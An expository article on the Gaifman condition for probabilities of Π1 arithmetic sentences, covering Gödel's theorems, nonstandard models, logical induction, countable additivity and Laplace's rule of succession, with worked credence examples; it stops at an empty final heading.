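# The Gaifman condition for Π1 sentences under logical uncertainty

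## What is a Π1 sentence, and how can a reasoner be uncertain about one?

The Gaifman condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, is a rule for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It relates the probability of a general claim about the natural numbers, "every number has property φ", to the probabilities of that claim's particular cases. It therefore bears on the old question of how confident someone should become in a mathematical generalisation after checking many cases and finding no exception. This question is easiest to pose for generalisations whose cases a computer can check one at a time, which logicians call Π1 sentences (pronounced "pi one").

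### Sentences that a computer can check case by case

A property of numbers is computable if some program, given any number n, halts and correctly answers whether n has it. Being prime is computable, for example, because a program can try every possible divisor below n. When φ is a computable property, "for every x, φ(x)" is a Π1 sentence. Replacing x with a particular number n gives an instance, φ(n), and running the program once on n settles whether that instance is true.

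Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence. It can be written as ∀x φ(x), where φ(x) is "2x + 4 is the sum of two primes". For example, φ(0) holds because 4 = 2 + 2, and φ(1) holds because 6 = 3 + 3. A program can decide any instance by checking the finitely many pairs of primes below 2x + 4. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception, though computers have searched up to about 4 × 10^18.

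A Σ1 ("sigma one") sentence has the form "there is an x with φ(x)", where φ is again computable. Denying a Π1 sentence amounts to asserting a Σ1 sentence. For example, denying Goldbach's conjecture means asserting that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.

Π2 sentences have the form "for every x there is a y with φ(x, y)", where a program can check φ for any given pair of numbers. The usual example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In Π2 form, it is the claim that for every x there is a y larger than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. Its negation, that there is an x beyond which no such pair occurs, is a Σ2 sentence.

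Yudkowsky (2016), in *Arithmetical hierarchy*, relates these classes to what observation can establish. One example is enough to verify a Σ1 sentence, and one counterexample is enough to refute a Π1 sentence. Neither is enough for a Π2 sentence such as the twin prime conjecture. Suppose someone proposes 10^100 as a counterexample, a number beyond which there are no twin primes. Finding a larger pair would refute the proposal, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, because the proposal is itself a Π1 sentence and the search may not have gone far enough. On Yudkowsky's account, observation can then provide only probabilistic evidence about the Π2 sentence. Each x for which a search finds a suitable y may raise confidence a little, and a long fruitless search for some x may lower it.

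Only unbounded quantifiers count in this classification. "For every x below 100, φ(x)" is shorthand for finitely many instances joined by "and", so a program can check all of them. Similarly, "for every x there is a twin prime pair between x and 2^x + 10" is a Π1 sentence, even though it is a stronger claim than the twin prime conjecture, because for each x a program only has to search up to 2^x + 10.

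### Peano arithmetic and the sentences it leaves open

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual list of axioms for the natural numbers. A few axioms specify how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are induction axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express. Each states that if 0 has the property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

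PA can prove the result of any computation that halts. So if φ is computable, PA proves φ(n) when it is true and proves its negation when it is false. A false Π1 sentence "for every x, φ(x)" has a counterexample n, and PA refutes the sentence by proving that φ(n) is false. If the sentence is true, PA proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every later instance by separate calculations, but no finite number of these proofs establishes the general sentence, because they leave open whether some later number is a counterexample. Proving the general sentence requires another argument, typically induction, and such a proof may not exist.

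Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true Π1 sentences have no proof in PA. His argument uses numbers as codes for proofs, which is possible because proofs are finite strings of symbols. For instance, the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the symbols 0 and = the codes 1 and 5, so the string "0 = 0" becomes 2^1 × 3^5 × 5^1 = 2430. A program can then decide whether n codes a correct proof in PA of the sentence coded by m by decoding both numbers and checking the proof line by line.

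Gödel constructed a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G in PA, which is a Π1 sentence. If PA proved G, some number n would code the proof. PA could verify this, and so would also prove the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Then no number codes a proof of G, so G is true. PA does not prove the negation of G either, given that it proves no falsehoods. If G is added as an axiom, the same construction yields a new unprovable sentence for the enlarged system. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to every consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise.

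G is artificial, but it is equivalent to a more natural sentence, "PA is consistent". This can be written in arithmetic as "for every x, x does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1", a Π1 sentence whose instances anyone with enough patience can test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, PA proves this equivalence, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent and therefore proves everything.

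If someone showed that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, they would have shown that the conjecture is true, because PA would refute it if it were false. The same inference fails for the twin prime conjecture, which is a Π2 sentence, because a false Π2 sentence need not have a counterexample that a finite computation can certify.

### Worlds in which every instance holds and the generalisation fails

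The standard numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each reachable from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. PA is meant to describe only these, but its axioms also allow other interpretations, which causes most of the difficulty with the Gaifman condition.

A world is a complete and consistent set of sentences. For each sentence of arithmetic, it contains either that sentence or its negation, so it represents one way in which every question of arithmetic could have an answer. One world consists of exactly the sentences that are true of the standard numbers. A nonstandard world is consistent with PA but contains at least one sentence that is false of the standard numbers.

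Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory from which we can build a nonstandard world. If this theory were contradictory, PA would prove "PA is consistent", which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The theory is therefore consistent, and every consistent theory extends to a complete world. This world contains "there is an x that codes a proof of 0 = 1". Since PA is in fact consistent, it proves "0 does not code such a proof", "1 does not code such a proof", and likewise for every standard number, so the world contains these sentences too. It therefore contains every standard instance of the Π1 sentence "no x codes a proof of 0 = 1", along with the negation of that sentence.

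Gödel called this condition ω-inconsistency ("omega-inconsistency"). It does not produce an ordinary contradiction, because a derivation of one could use only finitely many of the instances, and finitely many instances are always compatible with a counterexample further out. A structure that fits the nonstandard world contains all the standard numbers, followed by additional elements that also behave as PA's axioms require of numbers. The code of the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of these additional elements.

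Induction does not rule this out, because the world has a smallest counterexample, as induction requires. According to the sentences it contains, there is a smallest x that codes a proof of 0 = 1. This x is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other standard number.

A nonstandard world that is consistent with PA cannot contain a false Π1 sentence, because PA refutes every false Π1 sentence. It can, however, contain the negation of a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. Someone who accepts PA and has verified every instance checked so far, but is still unsure of the generalisation, is in effect assigning some probability to such a world.

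### Uncertainty about what follows

Ordinary probability theory deals with a different kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose output someone is trying to guess. If the person knows the program but not the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they did not see, their uncertainty is empirical, and thinking will not remove it. If they know everything about the set-up but have not worked out the result, for example when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, their uncertainty is logical, and they can reduce it by thinking.

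A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know every digit of π and whether each instance φ(n) is true. If it could also finish infinitely many checks, it would know which Π1 sentences are true. A limited reasoner has credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) that change as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with one row for each sentence and one column for each day. Each day the reasoner fills in a new column of credences, using what it has calculated or proved so far. One example is the sentence "1 + 1 + ... + 1 is even" with a long row of ones. Anyone can decide it by counting the ones, but counting takes time. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner has already worked out from what it could work out with more time.

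The usual laws of probability rule out this kind of uncertainty, because they require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rest of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfectly rational reasoner in the textbook sense must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating anything. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

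### Coherent probabilities and how a program can approach them

Coherence is still useful as a description of the beliefs that a limited reasoner is heading towards. An assignment P of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic is coherent if it satisfies the probability axioms and gives probability 1 to every theorem of the background theory, here PA. Contradictions then get probability 0, P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1, and a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that implies it.

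A coherent assignment spreads one unit of weight over the worlds consistent with PA, and P(φ) is the total weight of the worlds that contain φ. Suppose a reasoner puts weight 0.7 on the true world and 0.3 on a world that contains "PA is inconsistent". The reasoner then gives probability 0.7 to "PA is consistent", but probability 1 to "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for every standard n and to any finite conjunction of these instances. Coherence permits this combination, but the Gaifman condition would forbid it.

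A reasoner can be uncertain about a Π1 sentence in two ways. A limited reasoner may not yet know whether particular instances are true, which more computation will settle. A coherent reasoner is certain about every instance but may still be unsure of the generalisation.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that no program can compute a coherent assignment. To see why, suppose a program could compute P to any desired accuracy. It could then go through all sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one or its negation so that the conjunction of everything accepted so far has probability above 0. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program can find one by computing P more and more precisely. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of PA, since the negation of any theorem of PA has probability 0 and so is never accepted. But by Gödel's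 theorem, no program can produce such an extension.

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a more modest aim, a program that outputs a sequence of probability assignments P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. The probabilities of each sentence converge to a limit, and the limits together form a coherent assignment, which is computably approximable. Early assignments can be poor. For example, *Inductive Coherence* describes a program that assigns arbitrary probabilities to a theorem until it finds a proof, and probability 1 from then on.

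The definition puts no bound on how long convergence takes, which makes it more generous than it may look. Consider the rule "give Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 until an exception turns up, and 0 afterwards", with the program checking one more even number at each stage. If the conjecture is true, the probabilities stay at 1 for ever. If it is false, they drop to 0 at some stage and remain there. The limit is right in both cases, and yet if the conjecture is true, nobody watching the outputs ever learns from them that they have stopped changing. (A rule for one sentence is of course much less than a coherent assignment to all of them.)

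### Why Π1 sentences come first

A reasoner can settle each instance of a Π1 sentence by calculation. It can also confirm any true Σ1 sentence by searching until it finds an example, which gives a proof in PA. But calculation may never settle a true Π1 sentence. For example, a reasoner can check instances of "PA is consistent" forever without finding a counterexample or deriving the general sentence from PA, so it has to generalise from the instances to become confident.

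Each check of an instance of a Π1 sentence gives a definite answer, and a single failure refutes the sentence. Evidence about a Π2 sentence, which claims that for every x there is a suitable y, is much less clear, because a search that has not yet found a y for some x gives the reasoner little evidence either way.

Π1 sentences also express many things one would want to know about computations, such as that a given program never halts or never produces an output outside a certain range. Garrabrant and colleagues list as a desideratum for reasoning under logical uncertainty that belief in a Π1 sentence should approach certainty as the examples the reasoner has seen grow to include all of them.

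## What does the Gaifman condition require?

Let P assign a probability to every sentence, and let φ be a property that each number either has or lacks. The Gaifman condition is the equation

P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n → ∞.

The limit always exists, because the probabilities on the right can't fall below 0 and never rise as n grows, since adding an instance to a conjunction can't make it more probable. The limit is also their greatest lower bound, or infimum, and some authors write the condition that way. "For every x, φ(x)" implies each finite conjunction, so coherence alone ensures that its probability is at most the limit. The Gaifman condition adds that its probability is also at least the limit.

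Suppose someone is about to watch an endless series of coin tosses and thinks there is an even chance that the coin has heads on both sides. An ordinary coin lands heads on all of the first n tosses with probability 1/2^n, so the probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2^n, which tends to 1/2 as n grows. Coherence allows any probability from 0 to 1/2 for "every toss lands heads", but the Gaifman condition requires exactly 1/2. Someone who chose 0.2 would be giving probability 0.3 to a tail turning up eventually, but not on the first toss, the second, or any other toss one could specify.

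"There is" sentences have a matching rule:

P(there is an x with φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) or φ(1) or ... or φ(n)) as n → ∞.

These probabilities never fall, so the limit is their least upper bound, or supremum. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that the two rules are equivalent, and the proof needs little more than negation. "There is an x with φ(x)" denies "for every x, not φ(x)", so the rule for "for every" gives

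P(there is an x with φ(x)) = 1 − lim P(not φ(0) and ... and not φ(n)).

The conjunction on the right is true exactly when "φ(0) or ... or φ(n)" is false, so its probability is 1 − P(φ(0) or ... or φ(n)). Substituting this into the equation gives the rule for "there is", and the steps are reversible. A program that can check φ can also check "not φ", so imposing the condition on all Π1 sentences is equivalent to imposing it on all Σ1 sentences.

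### Gaifman's theorem about quantifiers

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, say his language had names for individuals and a few one-place predicates, but no way to say "every" or "some". Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to a full first-order language, which has both, and introduced the condition to connect quantified sentences with their instances. Scott and Krauss (1966), in *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, extended his work, partly by using a language in which one sentence can combine infinitely many others, and named the condition after him. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits Gaifman, Scott and Krauss with giving probability a counterpart to the model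 theory of deductive logic.

Gaifman's theorem states that if probabilities for the quantifier-free sentences obey the usual axioms, they extend to all sentences in exactly one way that satisfies the condition. In the coin example, "toss 0 lands heads and toss 3 lands tails" is a quantifier-free sentence. Gaifman and Snir prove the theorem for the language of arithmetic with added symbols for empirical matters such as coin tosses.

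To see why there is only one way, take a fair coin and the sentence "for every x there is a y larger than x such that toss y lands heads", which means that heads comes up infinitely often. For a fixed x, the probability that at least one of the n tosses after toss x lands heads is 1 − 1/2^n, which approaches 1 as n grows, so the rule for "there is" gives "some toss after x lands heads" probability 1. Any finite conjunction of these sentences for different x also has probability 1, so the rule for "for every" gives the whole sentence probability 1. The general proof works outwards from the innermost quantifiers in the same way, and the rules leave no choice at any stage.

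To show that a suitable extension exists, Gaifman and Snir treat each sentence as the set of worlds in which it is true. Suppose that each quantifier-free sentence in an infinite sequence implies the one before it, and that no world makes all of them true. Then one of them is false in every world and has probability 0. Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result of measure theory, can therefore extend the probabilities to the sets that quantified sentences describe. If the language has a symbol f for an unknown function, the theorem also requires that, for each n, the probability that f(n) is one of 0, 1, ..., k tends to 1 as k grows.

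### Which worlds it rules out

The limit on the right of the equation is the total weight of the worlds that contain every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. P(for every x, φ(x)) is the weight of those that also contain "for every x, φ(x)". The Gaifman condition requires the two to be equal, so worlds that contain every instance together with the negation of the generalisation must have total weight 0. The reasoner described earlier misses the condition by 0.3, because they put that much weight on a world that contains "PA is inconsistent".

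Hutter and colleagues make this exact in higher-order logic, where "every" can range over functions as well as objects. They call a world separating if every two different functions that the language can define differ at some argument with a name. In arithmetic, a generalisation that fails in such a world has a counterexample with a name. They prove that, in a language with countably many symbols, P satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when the worlds that are not separating have total weight 0. The only names one has to consider are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, since 3 + 5 and 2 × 4 are just other names for 8.

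### When every object has a name

If every object has a name, a generalisation seems to be nothing more than its instances. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) give the example that if swans form a sequence, "all swans are white" just means that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. They add that this picture can appeal even to someone who thinks the world may contain uncountably many things. Such a person may hold that inductive logic only has to help us with the countable sequence of things we will actually come across.

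Their Proposition 3 aims to derive the Gaifman condition from this picture. The language has names c0, c1, c2 and so on, and every world contains exactly the objects with these names. P gives probability 1 to any sentence that is true in all these worlds, and when two sentences are never true together, it gives "one or the other" the sum of their probabilities. The derivation has four steps:

1. P(there is an x with ψ(x)) is the weight of the set of worlds in which some object has ψ.
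2. Every object has a name, so this set is the union of the worlds where c0 has ψ, the worlds where c1 has ψ, and so on.
3. The weight of this infinite union is the limit of the weights of the finite unions, which cover only c0 to cn.
4. The weight of each finite union is P(ψ(c0) or ... or ψ(cn)), so the limit is the one in the Gaifman condition.

Step 2 depends on the fixed domain, because in a world with unnamed objects, one of them could satisfy ψ even if none of c0, c1, c2 and so on does. Step 3 depends on countable additivity, the principle that the weight of a union of non-overlapping sets, one for each natural number, is the sum of their weights. The assumptions about P provide only finite additivity, the same principle for finitely many sets.

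Mercier and colleagues derive countable additivity from a lemma they credit to Gaifman and Snir. But Gaifman and Snir prove the corresponding result only for assignments that already satisfy the Gaifman condition, so the derivation has a gap. Hutter and colleagues give a similar proof that explicitly assumes countable additivity, and the proof needs that assumption.

A fixed domain of named objects yields the Gaifman condition only when combined with countable additivity. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each natural number, exactly one ticket wins, and every ticket has the same chance. Every world contains the same tickets, each with a name. Finite additivity allows each ticket to have probability 0 while "some ticket wins" has probability 1. "Ticket 0 wins or ... or ticket n wins" then has probability 0 for every n, so the Gaifman condition would require "some ticket wins" to have probability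 0 as well.

Pure arithmetic is an extreme case. If every world consists of the standard numbers with the usual addition and multiplication, there is only one world, and every sentence is either true or false in it. Someone who is unsure about a Π1 sentence must therefore be considering more than this one world, and the axioms of PA don't rule out worlds with nameless elements.

### Three versions for Π1 sentences

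The condition has three versions that are easy to confuse but make quite different demands on a reasoner. The static equation, given at the start of this section, applies to a single assignment P. The conditional form concerns what P implies once the reasoner takes the checked instances as given. Gaifman inductivity concerns credences that change from day to day.

Suppose P is coherent with PA, and "for every x, φ(x)" is a true Π1 sentence. Then P assigns probability 1 to every finite conjunction of its instances, so the limit in the static equation is 1, and the sentence itself must have probability 1. The static equation therefore makes P assign probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, including "PA is consistent" and, if it is true, Goldbach's conjecture. Confidence in the sentence doesn't grow as more instances are checked, because P already includes the result of every check.

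The conditional form is closer to the ordinary idea of evidence. It requires that

P(for every x, φ(x) | φ(0) and ... and φ(n)) → 1 as n → ∞,

where the bar means "given that". Hutter and colleagues prove that this holds for a particular φ exactly when P satisfies the static equation for φ and gives "for every x, φ(x)" a probability above 0.

If P is coherent with PA, however, the conditional form adds nothing when the Π1 sentence is true. The instances already have probability 1, and conditioning on something certain changes no probabilities. So the left-hand side equals P(for every x, φ(x)) for every n, and it can tend to 1 only if that probability is 1.

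The conditional form describes learning only if the reasoner does not yet know whether the instances are true. This is easy to arrange for coin tosses. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, for example, the evidence can be findings about empirical predicates, while every sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 or 0 throughout. To learn from calculations in the same way, a reasoner must start with a prior that gives some true instances a probability below 1, even though PA proves them. It could treat "2x + 4 is the sum of two primes" as an unfamiliar predicate and record each calculation like a coin toss. But such a prior is not coherent with PA, and it leaves out whatever the rest of arithmetic implies about the instances.

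Gaifman inductivity avoids this difficulty by replacing the single prior with a sequence of credence assignments P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, one for each day. The reasoner eventually checks every instance, and its credence in each true Π1 sentence must tend to 1. The early assignments need not be coherent, so the reasoner can be unsure of an instance one day and certain of it the next.

Gaifman inductivity is a weak requirement at any particular time because it sets no deadline. A reasoner that has checked Goldbach's conjecture as far as computers have searched and still gives it credence 0.1 has not violated it. The requirement also applies to each sentence separately, so the reasoner may never be confident of all true Π1 sentences at once. It doesn't restrict credences in false Π1 sentences, so a reasoner that always had credence 1 in every Π1 sentence would satisfy it. It is therefore only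 interesting in combination with other requirements, such as giving up a generalisation after finding an exception.

If the daily credences converge to a coherent assignment, Gaifman inductivity is equivalent to the static equation holding for that limit. The limit gives probability 1 to each instance of a true Π1 sentence, so it satisfies the equation for that sentence exactly when it gives the sentence itself probability 1. Both versions therefore place the same requirement on the limit, but Gaifman inductivity allows the reasoner to be uncertain while its credences are still converging.

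### The dispute over countable additivity

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity as a requirement on rational belief. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* presents one of de Finetti's objections, which uses a fair lottery on the natural numbers. If each ticket has the same probability above 0, the probabilities add up to infinity. If each has probability 0, they add up to 0. Neither sum is 1, so someone whose beliefs are countably additive has to favour some tickets over others. De Finetti thought a person should be free to regard all the numbers as equally likely, and that the mathematics should allow this.

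The same attitude is possible towards Goldbach's conjecture. Someone might think there is a 0.3 chance that an exception exists, and see no reason to think any number is more likely than another to be the first exception. Each number then has probability 0 of being the first exception, and the 0.3 stays the same however many checks succeed. These beliefs are consistent with finite additivity but violate the Gaifman condition. A follower of de Finetti can fairly complain that the condition rules them out by assuming the disputed principle.

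Hutter and colleagues mention a related objection that real experience is always finite, so principles about infinite sums don't matter in practice. They reply that it is usually much easier to prove a result about the limit first and then improve on it, and that countable additivity can help find good priors for finite problems. Lopez-Wild similarly notes that many theorems about long-run learning depend on countable additivity, which Kolmogorov originally adopted for mathematical convenience. These are good reasons to use the principle, but they don't show that the person who keeps the 0.3 is irrational.

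Mercier and colleagues set the debate aside because their language has no infinitely long disjunctions. This is reasonable for their additivity axiom, which concerns only two sentences at a time, but it doesn't cover the Gaifman condition, which takes a limit over longer and longer disjunctions. The lottery assignment satisfies the axiom but violates the condition.

A better reply starts from a theorem of Hutter and colleagues. If the worlds include all the logically possible ones, including nonstandard worlds, then every finitely additive assignment of probabilities to sentences is also countably additive. Suppose that each sentence in an infinite sequence implies the one before it, and that no world contains them all. By the compactness theorem, some sentence in the sequence must be contradictory, since otherwise some world would contain the whole sequence. The probabilities therefore reach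 0 after finitely many steps, so no probability is lost in the limit. The same holds when the worlds are all those consistent with PA.

Even the fair lottery is a countably additive distribution of weight over all logically possible worlds. It puts all its weight on worlds in which the winning ticket is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Gaifman condition adds the requirement that such worlds get no weight. A defender of the condition can therefore argue from the nature of the numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on with nothing beyond them, without appealing to additivity.

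De Finetti could answer that his lottery player knows this too, and never meant to bet on a ticket without a number. This seems right for lotteries, but whether it holds for arithmetic depends on how much the reasoner already knows. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA refutes "n is the first exception" for every n, so a coherent reasoner gives each of these sentences probability 0. These zeros come from refutations rather than from treating open possibilities evenly, so the appeal of a fair lottery gives no reason to keep believing in an exception after excluding every number. But for a reasoner who has yet to do the calculations, any unchecked number could still be the first exception. De Finetti's objection is therefore more serious for the conditional form than for the static equation.

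The Gaifman condition and countable additivity are different principles. Gaifman and Snir observe that the condition reduces to countable additivity when the domain is countable, but in general not when it is uncountable. Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a line segment, and the language has a name for every point. The uniform probability is countably additive, but the rule for "there is" fails, because "the dart lands on one of these n points" has probability 0 for any finite list of points, while the dart certainly lands somewhere.

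Lopez-Wild defends countable additivity differently, arguing that a limited reasoner has no alternative. He proves that no program can compute a probability measure that is finitely but not countably additive on a countably generated collection of sets. In his framework, the program receives a set of numbers as an endless list of facts about that set, and it has to start giving approximate answers after reading finitely many of those facts.

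The fair lottery gives the set of all numbers probability 1 and every finite set probability 0, and no program can compute these probabilities. If the set is the set of all numbers, the program must output an approximation close to 1 after reading that the set contains 0, 1, 2 and so on up to some m. But the next item on the list might be that the set contains nothing above m + 1, in which case the set is finite and the right answer was 0. Countable additivity amounts to a kind of continuity, and a program that reads its input bit by bit can compute only continuous functions. Lopez-Wild concludes that a limited reasoner's credences must be countably additive if they are coherent, and that finite additivity alone can't be a norm for such reasoners, because "ought" implies "can".

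This argument does not carry over to probabilities on sentences. A sentence is a finite string, so a program can read all of it before answering. If we consider only statements that the lottery winner is, or is not, on a given finite list of tickets, a program can give every "is on the list" statement probability 0 and every "is not on the list" statement probability 1. These probabilities are finitely additive but not countably additive, and they are trivial to compute. For arithmetic, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and colleagues show that a program can approximate in the limit a coherent assignment that violates the Gaifman condition, but that no program can do this for an assignment that satisfies the condition for every sentence.

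## Why should checked instances push credence toward 1?

To learn from checking instances of a Π1 sentence, a reasoner must start with a prior P that leaves the results open. After each check it conditions on the result, so its new credence in any sentence is the old probability of that sentence given the result. If every check so far has succeeded, its credence in the Π1 sentence depends only on the prior probability of that sentence and the prior probability that all those checks would succeed.

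### The conditioning formula

Let U be the sentence "for every x, φ(x)", and let E_n be "φ(0) and ... and φ(n − 1)", which means that the first n checks succeed. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(U | E_n) = P(U and E_n) / P(E_n).

U implies E_n, so "U and E_n" is true exactly when U is true. The formula therefore simplifies to

P(U | E_n) = P(U) / P(E_n).

The numerator is fixed and P(E_n) never increases with n, so successful checks never lower credence in U. A single failure reduces it to 0. Each success divides the current credence by the probability the reasoner gave that success just before the check. If the reasoner thought success and failure equally likely, its credence in U doubles. If it was 99% sure of success, its credence rises by only about 1% of its previous value, and if it was certain, its credence stays the same.

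The formula also gives the credence's limit. Let L be the limit of P(E_n), which can't be less than P(U). If P(U) is above 0, the credence tends to P(U)/L, which equals 1 exactly when L = P(U), the Gaifman equation for U. If P(U) is 0, the credence is 0 after every successful check. So the credence tends to 1 exactly when the prior is positive and the Gaifman equation holds for U, an equivalence that Hutter and colleagues prove.

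### A worked example

Suppose the reasoner gives U a prior of 0.1, and gives probability 0.9/2^(k+1) to case k being the first counterexample, counting from k = 0. These probabilities are 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and so on, and they add up to 0.9. The first n checks succeed if U is true or if the first counterexample is case n or later, so

P(E_n) = 0.1 + 0.9/2^n.

After ten successes, P(E_10) is about 0.1009, so the credence in U is 0.1/0.1009, or about 0.991. The Gaifman equation holds because P(E_n) tends to 0.1, the prior of U, as n grows.

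Now suppose the reasoner also puts weight 0.05 on nonstandard worlds, in which every numbered case succeeds and the generalisation still fails. It takes this weight from the worlds with an ordinary counterexample, so case k is now the first counterexample with probability 0.85/2^(k+1), and

P(E_n) = 0.15 + 0.85/2^n.

Ten successes now bring the credence only to about 0.663, and it can never exceed 0.1/0.15 = 2/3.

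| Successful checks | Credence in U, no weight on nonstandard worlds | Credence in U, weight 0.05 on nonstandard worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.566 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.663 |
| 20 | 0.99999 | 0.66666 |

The checks eliminate ordinary counterexamples equally well under both priors. But they can't distinguish U from the nonstandard worlds, because every check is certain to succeed in either case. U starts with a weight of 0.1 and the nonstandard worlds with 0.05, and the checks never change that two-to-one ratio. Even a small weight on nonstandard worlds can keep credence in a generalisation near 0 if its prior is low enough. If U had started with a prior of one in a million, for example, the same weight of 0.05 would have held its credence below about 0.00002.

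The Gaifman equation doesn't determine how fast the credence rises. Suppose the prior still puts no weight on nonstandard worlds, but case k is the first counterexample with probability 0.9/((k+1)(k+2)), which makes late counterexamples more likely than under the previous prior. Then P(E_n) is 0.1 + 0.9/(n+1). Ten successes bring the credence to 0.55, and it takes 1,023 to reach 0.991. Which of the two priors is more sensible depends on whether small numbers are representative of all numbers.

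### Laplace's rule of succession

The Gaifman equation also holds when both sides are 0, and then checking cases never confirms the generalisation. This happens under the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each case succeeds with the same unknown chance θ, independently of the others, and that all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For a given θ, the first n cases all succeed with probability θ^n. Averaging over the possible values of θ gives

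P(E_n) = ∫ θ^n dθ = 1/(n+1), with θ running from 0 to 1.

After n successes, the next case therefore succeeds with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which approaches 1. But U is at most as probable as E_n for every n, and the probability of E_n, 1/(n+1), tends to 0, so the prior of U is 0. The credence in U after n successes is 0 divided by 1/(n+1), which is 0.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, use Goldbach's conjecture as their example. Computer searches have confirmed it for every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18, which gives 2 × 10^18 − 1 successful checks. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next even number is an exception is then only about 5 × 10^-19. But the probability that the next 2 × 10^18 even numbers all satisfy the conjecture is just 1/2, and the conjecture itself still has probability 0.

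The probability that every case succeeds is 0 because the chances of failure shrink too slowly. This probability is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Such a product stays above 0 only if the chances of failure have a finite sum. Here they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is infinite.

A finite population causes a milder version of the same problem. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) describes a calculation that the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918. An urn contains N balls, each black or white, and every possible number of black balls from 0 to N is equally likely. If the first n balls drawn are all black, the whole urn is black with probability (n+1)/(N+1). With 100 black balls drawn and 1,000 still in the urn, this is 101/1,101, or about 0.09. The probability is low because treating all the compositions as equally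 likely gives "all the balls are black" a prior of only 1/(N+1). As Zabell points out, a hypothesis with such a low prior unsurprisingly remains improbable until most of the balls have been drawn.

Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, accepted this consequence. He held that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future would always match the past. Zabell calls this defence "stonewalling". De Morgan later added that the rule's probabilities were minimums for someone who knew only the run of successes, and that other knowledge could raise them.

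Zabell replies that giving a generalisation a prior of 0 means being certain that it is false, which is not a way of expressing ignorance. The reply is especially strong in mathematics. For example, x² + x is even for every number x, because it equals x(x + 1) and one of these two factors is always even. A reasoner who applied Laplace's rule to this property would be certain that some number was an exception. Conditioning on a proof wouldn't help, because conditioning can't raise a probability of 0.

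Someone who proposes a conjecture has already singled out θ = 1, so a prior that treats this value like any other leaves out what the conjecture is about. This objection applies to the uniform prior even though, as a defender of Laplace could point out, it gives probability 0 to every exact value of θ, not just to 1.

### Carnap's zero probabilities for universal laws

Carnap's inductive logic has the same difficulty. Suppose each case is one of t types, and m of the first n cases were of a given type. In Carnap's continuum of inductive methods, the next case is of this type with probability (m + k)/(n + tk), where k is positive. A larger k makes the reasoner learn more slowly from the observed frequencies. Laplace's rule is the special case t = 2 and k = 1.

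With two types, success and failure, the chance of failure after n successes is k/(n + 2k). For any k, these chances sum to infinity over n, so a universal law has probability 0 under every method in the continuum.

The logician W. E. Johnson had derived the same formula before Carnap by assuming that the probability that the next case is of a given type depends only on how many cases there have been and how many were of that type. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, several philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s relaxed this assumption by letting the probability also depend on how many different types had been observed. A universal law can then have positive probability as long as every case so far has been of the same type.

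Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, stays closer to Carnap but lets the evidence change the inductive method. His correction rule gives an infinite run of uniform evidence a probability above 0, so the chances of failure must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Universal laws can then have positive prior and posterior probabilities even when there are infinitely many individuals.

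### Setting aside probability for the generalisation

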